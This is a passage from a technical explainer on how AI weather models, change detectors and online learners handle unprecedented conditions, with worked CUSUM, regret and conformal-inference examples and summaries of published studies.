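If the AI models had a cap near the local record, their advantage over the physics ensemble should have shrunk at thresholds further beyond that record. This often happened for wind. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every threshold, but WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell about 5% behind at the most extreme one in ten-day forecasts. In two-day forecasts, GenCast-mini was already 29% behind at the record and 36% behind at the most extreme threshold.

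The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 combinations of place and time went more than two standard deviations past the record, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The AI models gained mostly by giving fewer false alarms on days when no such record occurred, since the physics ensemble predicted these records about eight times as often as they happened. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's plain CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. The thresholds also came from ERA5, the AI models' training data, which may have put the physics ensemble at a disadvantage. When measured against ECMWF's own starting conditions, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics ensemble at the record itself, though most did better further past it.

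*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, November 2026), a review of 73 published studies, still favours physics-based models for record-breaking events. Only a handful of the studies dealt with records, though. Nearly all of those tested deterministic models, and the review left out preprints, so it provides little evidence about AI ensembles. The researchers write that they wouldn't be surprised by further AI gains soon. For record heat, the October studies are better evidence about current systems because they compare like with like. However, both cover only 2022, and neither shows that AI models predict the most extreme records well when they occur.

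### Storms removed from the training data

Record counts can't show whether a model succeeded because it extrapolated or because it had learned from something similar. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tackled this by controlling what the model learned from. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.) They retrained FourCastNet, a deterministic AI model, on several versions of the 1979–2015 data:

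- all the data
- the data without any sample containing a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger, which removed a quarter of the samples
- the data with a quarter of the samples removed at random, but with the strong storms kept
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic only, or in the western Pacific only

The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The threshold for removing samples was 988 hectopascals, and Category 5 storms in these data have central pressures below 970.

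The models trained with strong storms forecast the 20 test storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the model trained without them, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in that model's training data at the start of the forecast, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, nearly all the forecasts from the models trained with strong storms reached Category 5. The model trained without them kept Lee's pressure above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have led to a warning for a much weaker hurricane.

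This result came from the lack of strong storms in the training data, which weaker storms didn't make up for. Squared error can't explain it, because every version of the model had the same design and training method. The smaller dataset can't explain it either, since removing samples at random did little harm.

A model trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast Category 5 storms in the Atlantic with some skill because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The same was true of the western Pacific, where the model trained without strong local storms did about as well as the one trained on all the data on 3 of the 13 storms tested.

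The training data also contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Heat released by rising moist air drives tropical cyclones, while storms at higher latitudes draw on the contrast between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. To be useful, the training storms had to behave similarly in other ways as well as match in pressure.

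### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, killed five people and caused insured losses of about US$3 billion. Averaged over a 100 km square around the city, the ERA5 reanalysis shows 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest such total there in the AI weather models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted over 40 mm. FuXi predicted the right time and place, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

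Zhang and colleagues described GraphCast, among other models, as behaving as if it had a soft local cap, but here it exceeded the local maximum by more than 50%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to learning from similar events in other regions, which they call translocation. The storm was of a type common at higher latitudes, and the training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Even in Dubai, neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented, but their combination was new and carried more moisture north than any earlier storm there.

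The evidence from Dubai is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much. Sun and colleagues instead adjusted existing models on altered data and traced which regions influenced the forecasts. They found signs of translocation but no signs of extrapolation from weaker local storms. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the event well, so the Dubai case shows that AI models can match a physics model on a local record but doesn't show that they can surpass one.

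### Current models on severe cyclones

FourCastNet in those experiments was deterministic, and AI ensembles have since improved cyclone forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength, which were rare but mostly not unprecedented. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the observed position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. The comparison excludes 12 other storms because too few forecasts contained a storm that could be matched to the real one. In another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles tested, so FGN's result doesn't extend to every model and season.

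FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds up to intermediate lead times, and their ensembles gave inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. The training data may be the cause, since ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds and the models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after developers fine-tuned the models on better data. Both models got the relation between wind and pressure roughly right, with a correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's data.

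AI forecasts do not have to underestimate cyclone winds, and better training data seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. Its track forecasts are as accurate as those the best global models make a day later, and its intensity forecasts beat those of HAFS, a specialised physics model. It has run live since June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center uses it.

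### What kinds of novelty transfer

In their Dubai study, Sun and colleagues distinguish regional gray swans from global ones. A regional gray swan is stronger than anything in the local training data, but similar events at least as strong have happened elsewhere. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data. Fixed models can handle some regional gray swans, as they did in Dubai and in the experiments that removed one ocean's storms from the training data. In the only controlled test of a global gray swan, the model failed, but the test covered only one type of storm and one fairly old model.

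It isn't clear whether most heat records are new to a global model. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that a new local record may resemble conditions the model has learned from elsewhere, and neither October study separated records with such counterparts from those without. Deserts, for example, get as hot as Lytton did in 2021. If learning from other regions works for heat as it does for cyclones, hot desert afternoons would help a model forecast Lytton's heat only if the air above them behaved as it did over Canada that week. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast that heatwave about as well as HRES at individual places, but worse over the whole region and period.

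Without adapting, a model can predict some aspects of an unprecedented event well and others poorly. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than physics models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models missed how abruptly temperatures would fall. Messori and colleagues suggest that the AI models may have got the timing right because the front moved at a typical speed, which they had learned from earlier fronts. With a forecast like this, people could know when to prepare but still be unprepared for the severity.

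A model's average accuracy doesn't show which events it can't handle. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones was as good as the others on everyday weather and storm tracks. A better check is to search the training data for events that work the same way as the one in question and are at least as strong, as Sun and colleagues did for Dubai. If there are none, developers may be able to add simulated ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, for example, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generated such storms from ordinary hurricanes.

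## How quickly can a system tell that conditions have changed?

A system can detect a large change within a few measurements but can need thousands to detect a small one. Change detection means deciding from a stream of data that the process producing it has changed. Its speed has a mathematical limit, which depends on how strongly the change affects the data and how many false alarms people will accept. Real detectors are often much slower than this limit, partly because their designers can't know in advance what the new conditions will look like.

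### The CUSUM test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold.

Suppose a sensor's readings normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and after a change they vary around 1. For each reading *x*, the test calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(*x*) = ln[*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)]

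Here *f*₀ is the probability density of the reading in normal conditions and *f*₁ is its density after the change. The log ratio is positive if the reading fits the new conditions better. In this example it equals *x* − 0.5.

The test adds each ratio to a running sum *W* and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ))

Without the reset, a long normal period would build up a large negative total, which the evidence of a change would then have to cancel. The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold. In this invented sequence, the change comes after the fourth reading:

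| Reading | Log-likelihood ratio | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

A threshold of 2 gives an alarm on the third reading after the change. A threshold of 0.3 would have given a false alarm before the change.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a simulation in which the mean shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM algorithm detected the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alarm at reading 112. A delay of 60 readings lasts one second if a sensor takes 60 readings per second, or about two months if it takes one per day.

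### The shortest possible delay

Gary Lorden proved that no test can beat a certain delay, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to his work, sets out:

worst-case mean delay ≥ approximately ln(γ) / *D*

γ is the mean number of samples between false alarms when nothing has changed. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell the new conditions from the old. It equals the average log-likelihood ratio of a sample taken after the change, so it is the amount of evidence that each new sample supplies. "Worst-case" means that the change comes at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful earlier readings.

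CUSUM shows where the formula comes from. An alarm threshold of ln(γ) keeps false alarms at least γ samples apart on average. After the change, its running sum rises by about *D* per sample, so it reaches that threshold in about ln(γ)/*D* samples.

If the mean of a bell curve shifts by *m* standard deviations, *D* is *m*²/2. With γ = 1,000,000, ln(γ) is 13.8, and the delays are:

| Shift in the mean | *D* | Samples | At 50 samples a second | At one sample an hour |
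|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 | 2,763 | 55 seconds | 115 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 28 | 0.55 seconds | 28 hours |
| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 3 | 0.06 seconds | 3 hours |

These are first-order approximations. The formula leaves out smaller terms and becomes accurate only as γ grows very large, so it can be off by a few samples. That error matters much more when the result is 3 than when it is 2,763.

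The drone in the earlier time budget met its 1.1-second deadline because detection took 0.1 seconds. If the gust had moved its sensor readings by only one standard deviation, detection would have taken about 0.55 seconds, and the new parameters would have been ready after 1.25 seconds, which is too late.

A detector that averages a million samples between false alarms will raise one about every 114 years at one sample an hour, but every 5.6 hours at 50 samples a second. To get one false alarm a year at the faster rate, γ, the average number of samples between false alarms, must be about 1.6 billion. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so for a shift of one standard deviation it rises only from 28 samples to about 42, or 0.85 seconds.

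When a change must be detected by a deadline, a test with a short average delay can still be late too often. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) therefore judges a test by its chance of raising an alarm within a fixed window after the change. When the window is a single sample, the best test is the Shewhart chart, which looks only at the latest reading. Allowing a false alarm on one normal reading in a million puts the chart's threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the normal mean. The first reading after a shift of three standard deviations has only a 4% chance of passing that threshold, but after a shift of six the chance is 89%. Noticing a physical extreme that a sensor measures directly, such as record heat, is therefore often the easy part of adapting to it.

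Detectors of subtler changes can take much longer than the theoretical limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) detectors took to notice that a language model had started making false claims. With a false alarm every 100 tokens on average, the limit was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11–13 tokens when they caught the change, but they caught fewer than a third of the changes, and their average delay including misses was 56–66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. The limit is uncertain because it comes from a simple Gaussian model that fits these data poorly.

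### When nobody knows what the new conditions look like

CUSUM needs *f*₁, the distribution after the change, which is unknown for an unprecedented event. A wrong guess can make detection much slower. Suppose the test is designed for a shift of one standard deviation but the real shift is 0.4. The average step after the change is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the sum tends to fall, and only a run of unusually high readings can set off the alarm. With the threshold at 13.8, a standard approximation puts the delay at about 800 samples, compared with about 170 for a test designed for the true shift. If the readings shift down instead of up, the alarm will practically never go off.

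The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the size of the shift from the data instead of relying on a guess. For every possible starting time, it finds the size that best explains the readings since then and scores how much better that shift explains them than no change would. It raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold. Lorden showed that this test matches his limit to first order without knowing the size of the shift. But the amount of calculation grows with the length of the record, so practical versions search only a recent window. Mixture tests average over possible shift sizes instead of choosing the best one.

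Another approach estimates the new distribution from a window of recent readings and feeds the estimate into CUSUM. The window length is hard to choose, so *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) combines windows of several lengths. The new distribution must still be learned during detection, and Lee and Xie (2026) show in *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation* how errors in an estimate made from few observations reduce the evidence gained from each sample and so affect the delay.

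These methods still assume a general form for the change, such as a shift in the mean. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not. It ranks each new observation by how badly the model predicted it, compared with earlier observations. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely. The method keeps a running score that tends to grow when some ranks become more likely than others, and it raises an alarm if the score reaches 100 times its starting value. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the method runs. On three datasets, including medical spending and bicycle rentals, it detected harmful changes after 116–190 observations on average, while a method that tracked prediction failures directly took 537–803. At one observation an hour, WATCH would need five to eight days, which is longer than many heatwaves.

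### When observations depend on each other

The calculated delays assume independent samples, but a gust lasts much longer than the fiftieth of a second between readings, so consecutive readings are related. If each run of five readings were almost identical, it would supply about as much evidence as one reading, and the 0.55-second delay would become roughly 2.8 seconds. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how the statistician T. L. Lai extended the theory to dependent data. His version replaces *D* with the average evidence that each new sample adds to the earlier ones.

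Dependence between consecutive errors can also cause false alarms. Guo and Su's *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a detector for monitoring models that predict the paths of nearby vehicles. Even in familiar conditions, the models' errors alternate between a low and a high level as traffic changes, so a simple test can wrongly flag a busy junction as a new environment. The detector compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from the training data to account for this normal switching. When set to catch 95% of abnormal cases, it wrongly flagged 24% of normal ones on highways and 39% in dense urban traffic, both far too many for a car that stopped at every alarm. Methods that judged each moment separately wrongly flagged 57–78%.

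### When the right answers arrive late

Drift detectors mostly monitor a deployed model's mistakes. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate rises past a threshold, while ADWIN compares older and newer results within a recent window. Both need the correct answers, known as labels, but don't need a description of the new conditions.

Labels often come late. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives as examples fraud that a bank confirms only after a dispute and loans that default months after approval. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank can't observe whether a customer it turned down would have repaid. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly evaluate fraud models over 120 days or more.

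Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how late labels delay detection. With immediate labels, a detector found a concept shift after 1,300 samples. When the labels came 1,000 samples late, it took 2,300 samples, and when they came 2,000 late, it took 3,300. A better test cannot remove the delay caused by waiting for labels.

A detector that monitors only the inputs doesn't need labels, but it will miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. It may also react to changes that don't matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

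Even when labels arrive promptly, detectors trade speed against misses and false alarms. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) compared ten detectors on 16 data streams, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM reacted more slowly and gave few false alarms, although in Oda's tests it gave them in 80% of the runs where nothing changed.

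Differences in the monitored model may explain part of that disagreement. On one stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM went 238,456 samples between false alarms when it monitored one simple classifier, but only 1,408 when it monitored another. A drift detector's published false alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to its performance with a different model.

### Can a neural network recognise unfamiliar inputs?

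A neural network could in principle flag a strange input immediately, without labels or a run of samples. Many methods use the network's confidence as the signal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

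Li and colleagues argue that low confidence means only that a network's output doesn't clearly favour one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, because its training didn't require it to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both. Increasing model size reduces this problem only slowly. Even with the largest model's internal features, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images ranked an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one over 5% of the time.

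A camera system that rejects 5% of familiar images would raise an average of 2.5 false alarms a second when processing 50 familiar images a second. It could reduce these by waiting for evidence from several images, as CUSUM does, but that would slow detection.

Detectors do better on kinds of change included in their training data. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) trained a detector to recognise seven kinds of change in the starting scene or instructions of a simulated robot arm. The detector caught 84.6% of the changed cases and raised false alarms in 6.2% of normal ones. It caught every change of camera position, but only 61% of changes in the layout of objects. Its training included all seven kinds, so it would probably do worse on a change that nobody anticipated.

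Changes in how a machine responds to commands can be harder to detect than strange sensor readings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing. The best detector caught added sensor noise almost at once, with almost no false alarms. When a fault changed the main engine's effect, the detector that best separated faulty flights from normal ones never raised an alarm in the remaining 334 steps. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal validation data. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged 88% of the normal ones.

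Combining signals can improve detection a little. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a monitor for harmful language model behaviour caught 38.8% of failures with a false-positive rate of 1%. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text raised the share of failures caught to 44.8%.

### Noticing a change and knowing what to do

An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause a failure. Zhu and colleagues' robot completed its task in 751 of 1,400 changed cases, so stopping at every unfamiliar scene would have been unnecessary more than half the time. A second model predicted failure from the robot's movements and internal signals. After 60 actions, it ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one 85% of the time, but by then the robot had used more than a quarter of its 220-action limit.

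When a change matters, the right response depends on what changed. A concept shift calls for retraining, but retraining after a covariate shift may waste scarce labels. In one of Oda's experiments, retraining after a concept shift raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. After a covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

Oda's monitor tracks changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and answers (concept shifts). In 40 runs it made no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of every change correctly, but it needed 500–1,650 samples for a diagnosis, which would take 10–33 seconds at 50 samples a second. Oda's version of WATCH caught the sharpest concept shifts in 34–51 samples but missed some of the subtler ones.

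If the new inputs barely overlap with the old ones, the monitor reports that it can't compare them. An electricity company would face this in its first 45 °C heatwave. Oda recommends collecting new data in such cases, although none of the shifts in the main benchmark was large enough to test this diagnosis. A cautious fallback can start sooner, because it doesn't depend on knowing exactly what changed.

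### When the first sign is already the harm

All these delays are measured in samples from the new conditions, so the system has to survive long enough to collect a few. A drone that suddenly loses a rotor close to the ground may crash before then. Detectors that rely on the system's mistakes are especially unsuitable here, because the first mistake may be the crash. A more sensitive threshold doesn't help either if the data before the event look normal.

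The system then needs a signal that changes earlier. Guo and Su's detector can respond to poor predictions of other vehicles' paths before any collision, and Zhu and colleagues' method checks the scene before the robot moves. Weather forecasts can give days of warning, as they did before the November storms in San Francisco. Trouble with one vehicle can also warn the rest of its fleet, as Waymo's flood incident in April did.

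Sometimes designers can delay the harm instead. Itkin points out that if the alarm comes ten tokens late, the reader has already seen the false claim. A chatbot could hold back its latest 20 tokens, which would often give the detector enough time to flag the errors it catches before the reader sees them. The detector would still miss more than two-thirds of errors.

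## How much must a system experience before online learning helps?

After detecting a change, a system still needs examples of the new conditions to learn from. A simple online learner can remove most of a large, steady error within 4 to 22 observations, but mathematical guarantees of good performance often apply only after hundreds or thousands. As with detection, how long this takes depends mainly on how often observations arrive.

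### Online gradient descent

Online learning runs in rounds. In round *t*, the learner chooses *x*ₜ, such as a forecast or a set of parameters. It then observes its loss, *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ), and updates before the next round.

The standard update is online gradient descent. The gradient, ∇*f*ₜ, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes the method in two steps:

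*y*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − η × ∇*f*ₜ(*x*ₜ)

*x*ₜ₊₁ = the permitted choice closest to *y*ₜ₊₁

The first step moves against the gradient by an amount that depends on the step size η. The second keeps the result within limits the designer set.

Suppose an electricity company forecasts a district's hourly demand with a single number *x*, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(*x* − *y*)², where *y* is the actual demand. The gradient is *x* − *y*, so the update becomes:

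*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) × *x*ₜ + η × *y*ₜ

This is an exponentially weighted average. With η at 0.1, each new forecast is 90% of the old forecast plus 10% of the latest reading. Unlike test-time adaptation, the method needs the correct answer after every round.

### The trade-off between speed and noise

Suppose demand varies randomly around a steady level with a standard deviation of σ, and the level jumps. Each observation removes a fraction η of the forecast's remaining error from the jump, so (1 − η)ⁿ of that error is left after *n* observations. But the forecast also follows the random variation, which adds an error with a standard deviation of σ × √(η/(2 − η)).

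| Step size | Observations to remove 90% of the jump | With hourly data | At 50 readings a second | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 9.6 days | 4.6 seconds | 0.07σ |
| 0.1 | 22 | 22 hours | 0.44 seconds | 0.23σ |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 hours | 0.08 seconds | 0.58σ |

The best step size depends on how large the jump is and how long the new conditions last. During a 24-hour heatwave that raises demand by 5σ, a step of 0.1 leads to a total squared error of about 132σ², compared with 41σ² for a step of 0.5. These totals exclude the unavoidable error from random variation.

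Over a whole year, however, the slower learner does better. Including the return to normal after the heatwave, total error is about 700σ² for the slower learner and 3,000σ² for the faster one, because the faster learner follows random noise in thousands of ordinary hours. A company that chose its step size by average annual error would pick the slower learner, which does three times worse in the heatwave.

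The company could use a small step in normal conditions and a large one after an alarm. That works well for a jump of 5σ, which a good detector can flag within one or two observations. For a subtle change, waiting for the alarm may use up most of the time the larger step saves.

### Static regret and what it hides

Regret is the extra loss a learner suffers compared with a stated benchmark. The benchmark for static regret is the best single choice for the whole period, picked with hindsight:

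static regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − min over *x* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*)

Hazan's textbook proves that online gradient descent, with steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√*t*, has static regret of at most 1.5 × *GD*√*T* after *T* rounds. *D* is the greatest distance between two permitted choices, and *G* is the steepest possible gradient. The bound holds for any sequence of convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses, however they arise. If *D* and *G* are both 1, the average regret per round is at most 0.05 after 900 rounds.

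Low static regret doesn't show that a learner adapts to change, because static regret compares the learner with a single fixed choice. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) gives a simple example. A learner chooses *x* between 0 and 1, and its loss is *x* in each round of the first half and −*x* in each round of the second. Every fixed choice has a total loss of zero, so a learner that always picks 0 has no static regret. Yet in each round of the second half, its loss is 1 higher than if it had switched to *x* = 1.

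Static regret can hide failure in a short event even more easily. Suppose *x* is the amount of reserve power a company keeps ready, and a full reserve costs 1 in an ordinary hour and saves 100 in an hour of extreme heat. In a year with 24 hours of extreme heat, the best fixed choice is no reserve, because the cost of 8,736 exceeds the saving of 2,400. A learner that never keeps a reserve therefore has zero static regret for the year, even though it fails completely in the heatwave.

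Optimising for static regret can also make a learner very slow to adapt. For losses like the squared error above, the textbook shows that steps of 1/*t* give much lower static regret, which grows only with the logarithm of *T*. With those steps, the forecast is the average of all past readings. After 10,000 hours of history, it would need another 90,000 hours, or more than ten years, to remove 90% of the error caused by a jump.

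### Dynamic and adaptive regret

Dynamic regret uses a benchmark *u*ₜ that can change every round:

dynamic regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − Σ *f*ₜ(*u*ₜ)

No learner can keep up with a benchmark that moves arbitrarily, so the guarantees depend on its path length *P*, the total distance it moves. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, give this bound for online gradient descent with a constant step:

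dynamic regret ≤ 7*D*²/(4η) + *DP*/η + η*TG*²/2

A larger step shrinks the first two terms because it helps the learner catch up, but it increases the last term because it makes the learner overreact. The weighted average has the same trade-off.

Suppose *D* and *G* are both 1 and the best answer jumps once across the whole permitted range, so *P* is also 1. With the best possible step, the bound becomes √(5.5*T*), or √(5.5/*T*) per round:

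| Rounds | With hourly data | Guaranteed limit on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 day | 0.48 |
| 550 | 23 days | 0.10 |
| 2,200 | 92 days | 0.05 |

Regret in a single round can be at most 1, so for an event of 24 rounds the guarantee allows nearly half of the worst possible regret. The exact constants depend on the proof. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) gives a slightly looser bound, which falls to 0.10 after 1,000 rounds instead of 550.

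These are worst-case limits, so a learner facing a single clean jump can do far better, as the weighted average does. But Zhang, Lu and Zhou prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(*T*(1 + *P*)), up to constant factors, so a better update rule can't make the guarantee strong for a very short event.

The calculation also assumes that the designer knows the path length in advance and sets the step to match. To avoid this, Zhang, Lu and Zhou run several copies of online gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before. They combine the copies' answers, giving more weight to copies that have performed well. For a year of hourly data, the method needs only eight copies. Other methods restart the learner at intervals, but one of them needs a known upper limit on how much the losses will change, as *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret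 Simultaneously* (2020) notes, and nobody has that limit for an unprecedented event.

Adaptive regret deals with short events more directly. It is the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds, so low losses during the rest of the year can't offset high losses on one day. But Zhang, Lu and Zhou cite an early guarantee for convex losses that grows slightly faster than √*T*, where *T* is the length of the whole run. For a year of hourly data, √*T* is about 94. If a learner can lose at most 1 per hour, it can't lose more than 24 in a 24-hour event, so this guarantee is too loose to limit its regret during the event. Later methods have improved the bound.

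### Adaptive conformal inference

A forecasting system that hasn't yet learned to predict the new conditions can still respond to a change by widening its margin of error. Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast. A simple version finds the distance from the true value that 90% of past forecasts stayed within, then extends the range that far above and below the new forecast. If the order of the data doesn't matter, the range contains the true value about 90% of the time. After a sudden change, however, the past errors are smaller than the current ones, so the ranges are too narrow.

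Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the width after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate the method currently uses to choose the range, and errₜ is 1 if the last range missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. Gibbs and Candès set the step γ to 0.005 in their experiments. With that step and a target of 0.1, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

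They prove the following for any data whatsoever:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

If αₜ starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/*T*, so average coverage is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the target only after about 3,600 observations, or 150 days of hourly data. Every one of the first 200 ranges could miss without violating the bound. If the count starts at the onset of a heatwave, when αₜ could have drifted to any value it can take, the right-hand side becomes 202/*T*, and the same guarantee takes about 168 days. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal prediction.

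The method usually responds much faster than the bound implies. Gibbs and Candès also analyse a simplified case without randomness, in which the miss rate rises in proportion to αₜ on each side of its ideal value. When the ranges start too narrow, 90% of the coverage error disappears after roughly 460–510 observations, or about three weeks of hourly data.

A violent change produces a quicker but less useful response. After 23 misses in a row, αₜ falls below zero and the method outputs an infinite range, which can't miss. It could then reach its 90% target by mixing infinite ranges with occasional misses, neither of which would be useful to an electricity company. A step of 0.05 would cut the run of misses to three and the 3,600 observations to 380, but the width of the ranges would vary much more in ordinary conditions.

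In tests on stock prices, the adaptive method kept its coverage close to 90% for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while a version with αₜ fixed did not. But Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so their results can't show how the method did in the first days of the crisis.

### Variants that respond faster

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoid choosing a single step size. Like Zhang, Lu and Zhou, they run eight versions in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and favour those that did well recently. Their error bound applies to any stretch of a chosen length, which they set to 500 observations in their experiments.

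In one simulation, the jumps in the data were small, then large, then small again. An earlier method that weighted all past performance equally was slow to increase its step size when the large jumps began and never reduced it afterwards. The new method increased its step size sooner and reduced it when the jumps became small again. It was slightly less accurate when nothing changed, because its step size can never shrink to zero.

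The stored errors can also be out of date. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, point out that most methods never revise them, so the range still reflects an older version's mistakes even after the forecasting model has learned the new conditions. Their method recalculates all the errors in a recent window with the latest model after every observation.

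Jun and Ohn tested their method on simulated data in which the relation between inputs and answers changed abruptly after 250 steps. With the basic adaptive rule and a coverage target of 90%, the method's predicted ranges contained 90.5% of outcomes in one setting. Without recalculation, the same model's ranges contained 95.5% but were 43% wider. On real data, including electricity prices and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, the new method's coverage stayed almost constant, while the other methods' coverage fell sharply and recovered gradually. Jun and Ohn averaged coverage over 250 steps, so these results don't show how many forecasts missed immediately after a change. The fast recalculation works only for certain kinds of model, which don't include large neural networks trained in the usual way.

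### Forecasting electricity demand in extreme weather

A forecast of electricity demand for the next 24 hours contains 24 hourly values, but during a heatwave their errors are closely related, so a day of data may provide little more evidence than a single observation.

Suppose a company corrects its forecasts once a day with a weighted average of past errors, and a five-day heatwave makes the uncorrected forecast 2,000 megawatts too low throughout:

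| Day of the heatwave | Shortfall with a step of 0.1 | Shortfall with a step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 2 | 1,800 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 3 | 1,620 MW | 500 MW |
| 4 | 1,458 MW | 250 MW |
| 5 | 1,312 MW | 125 MW |

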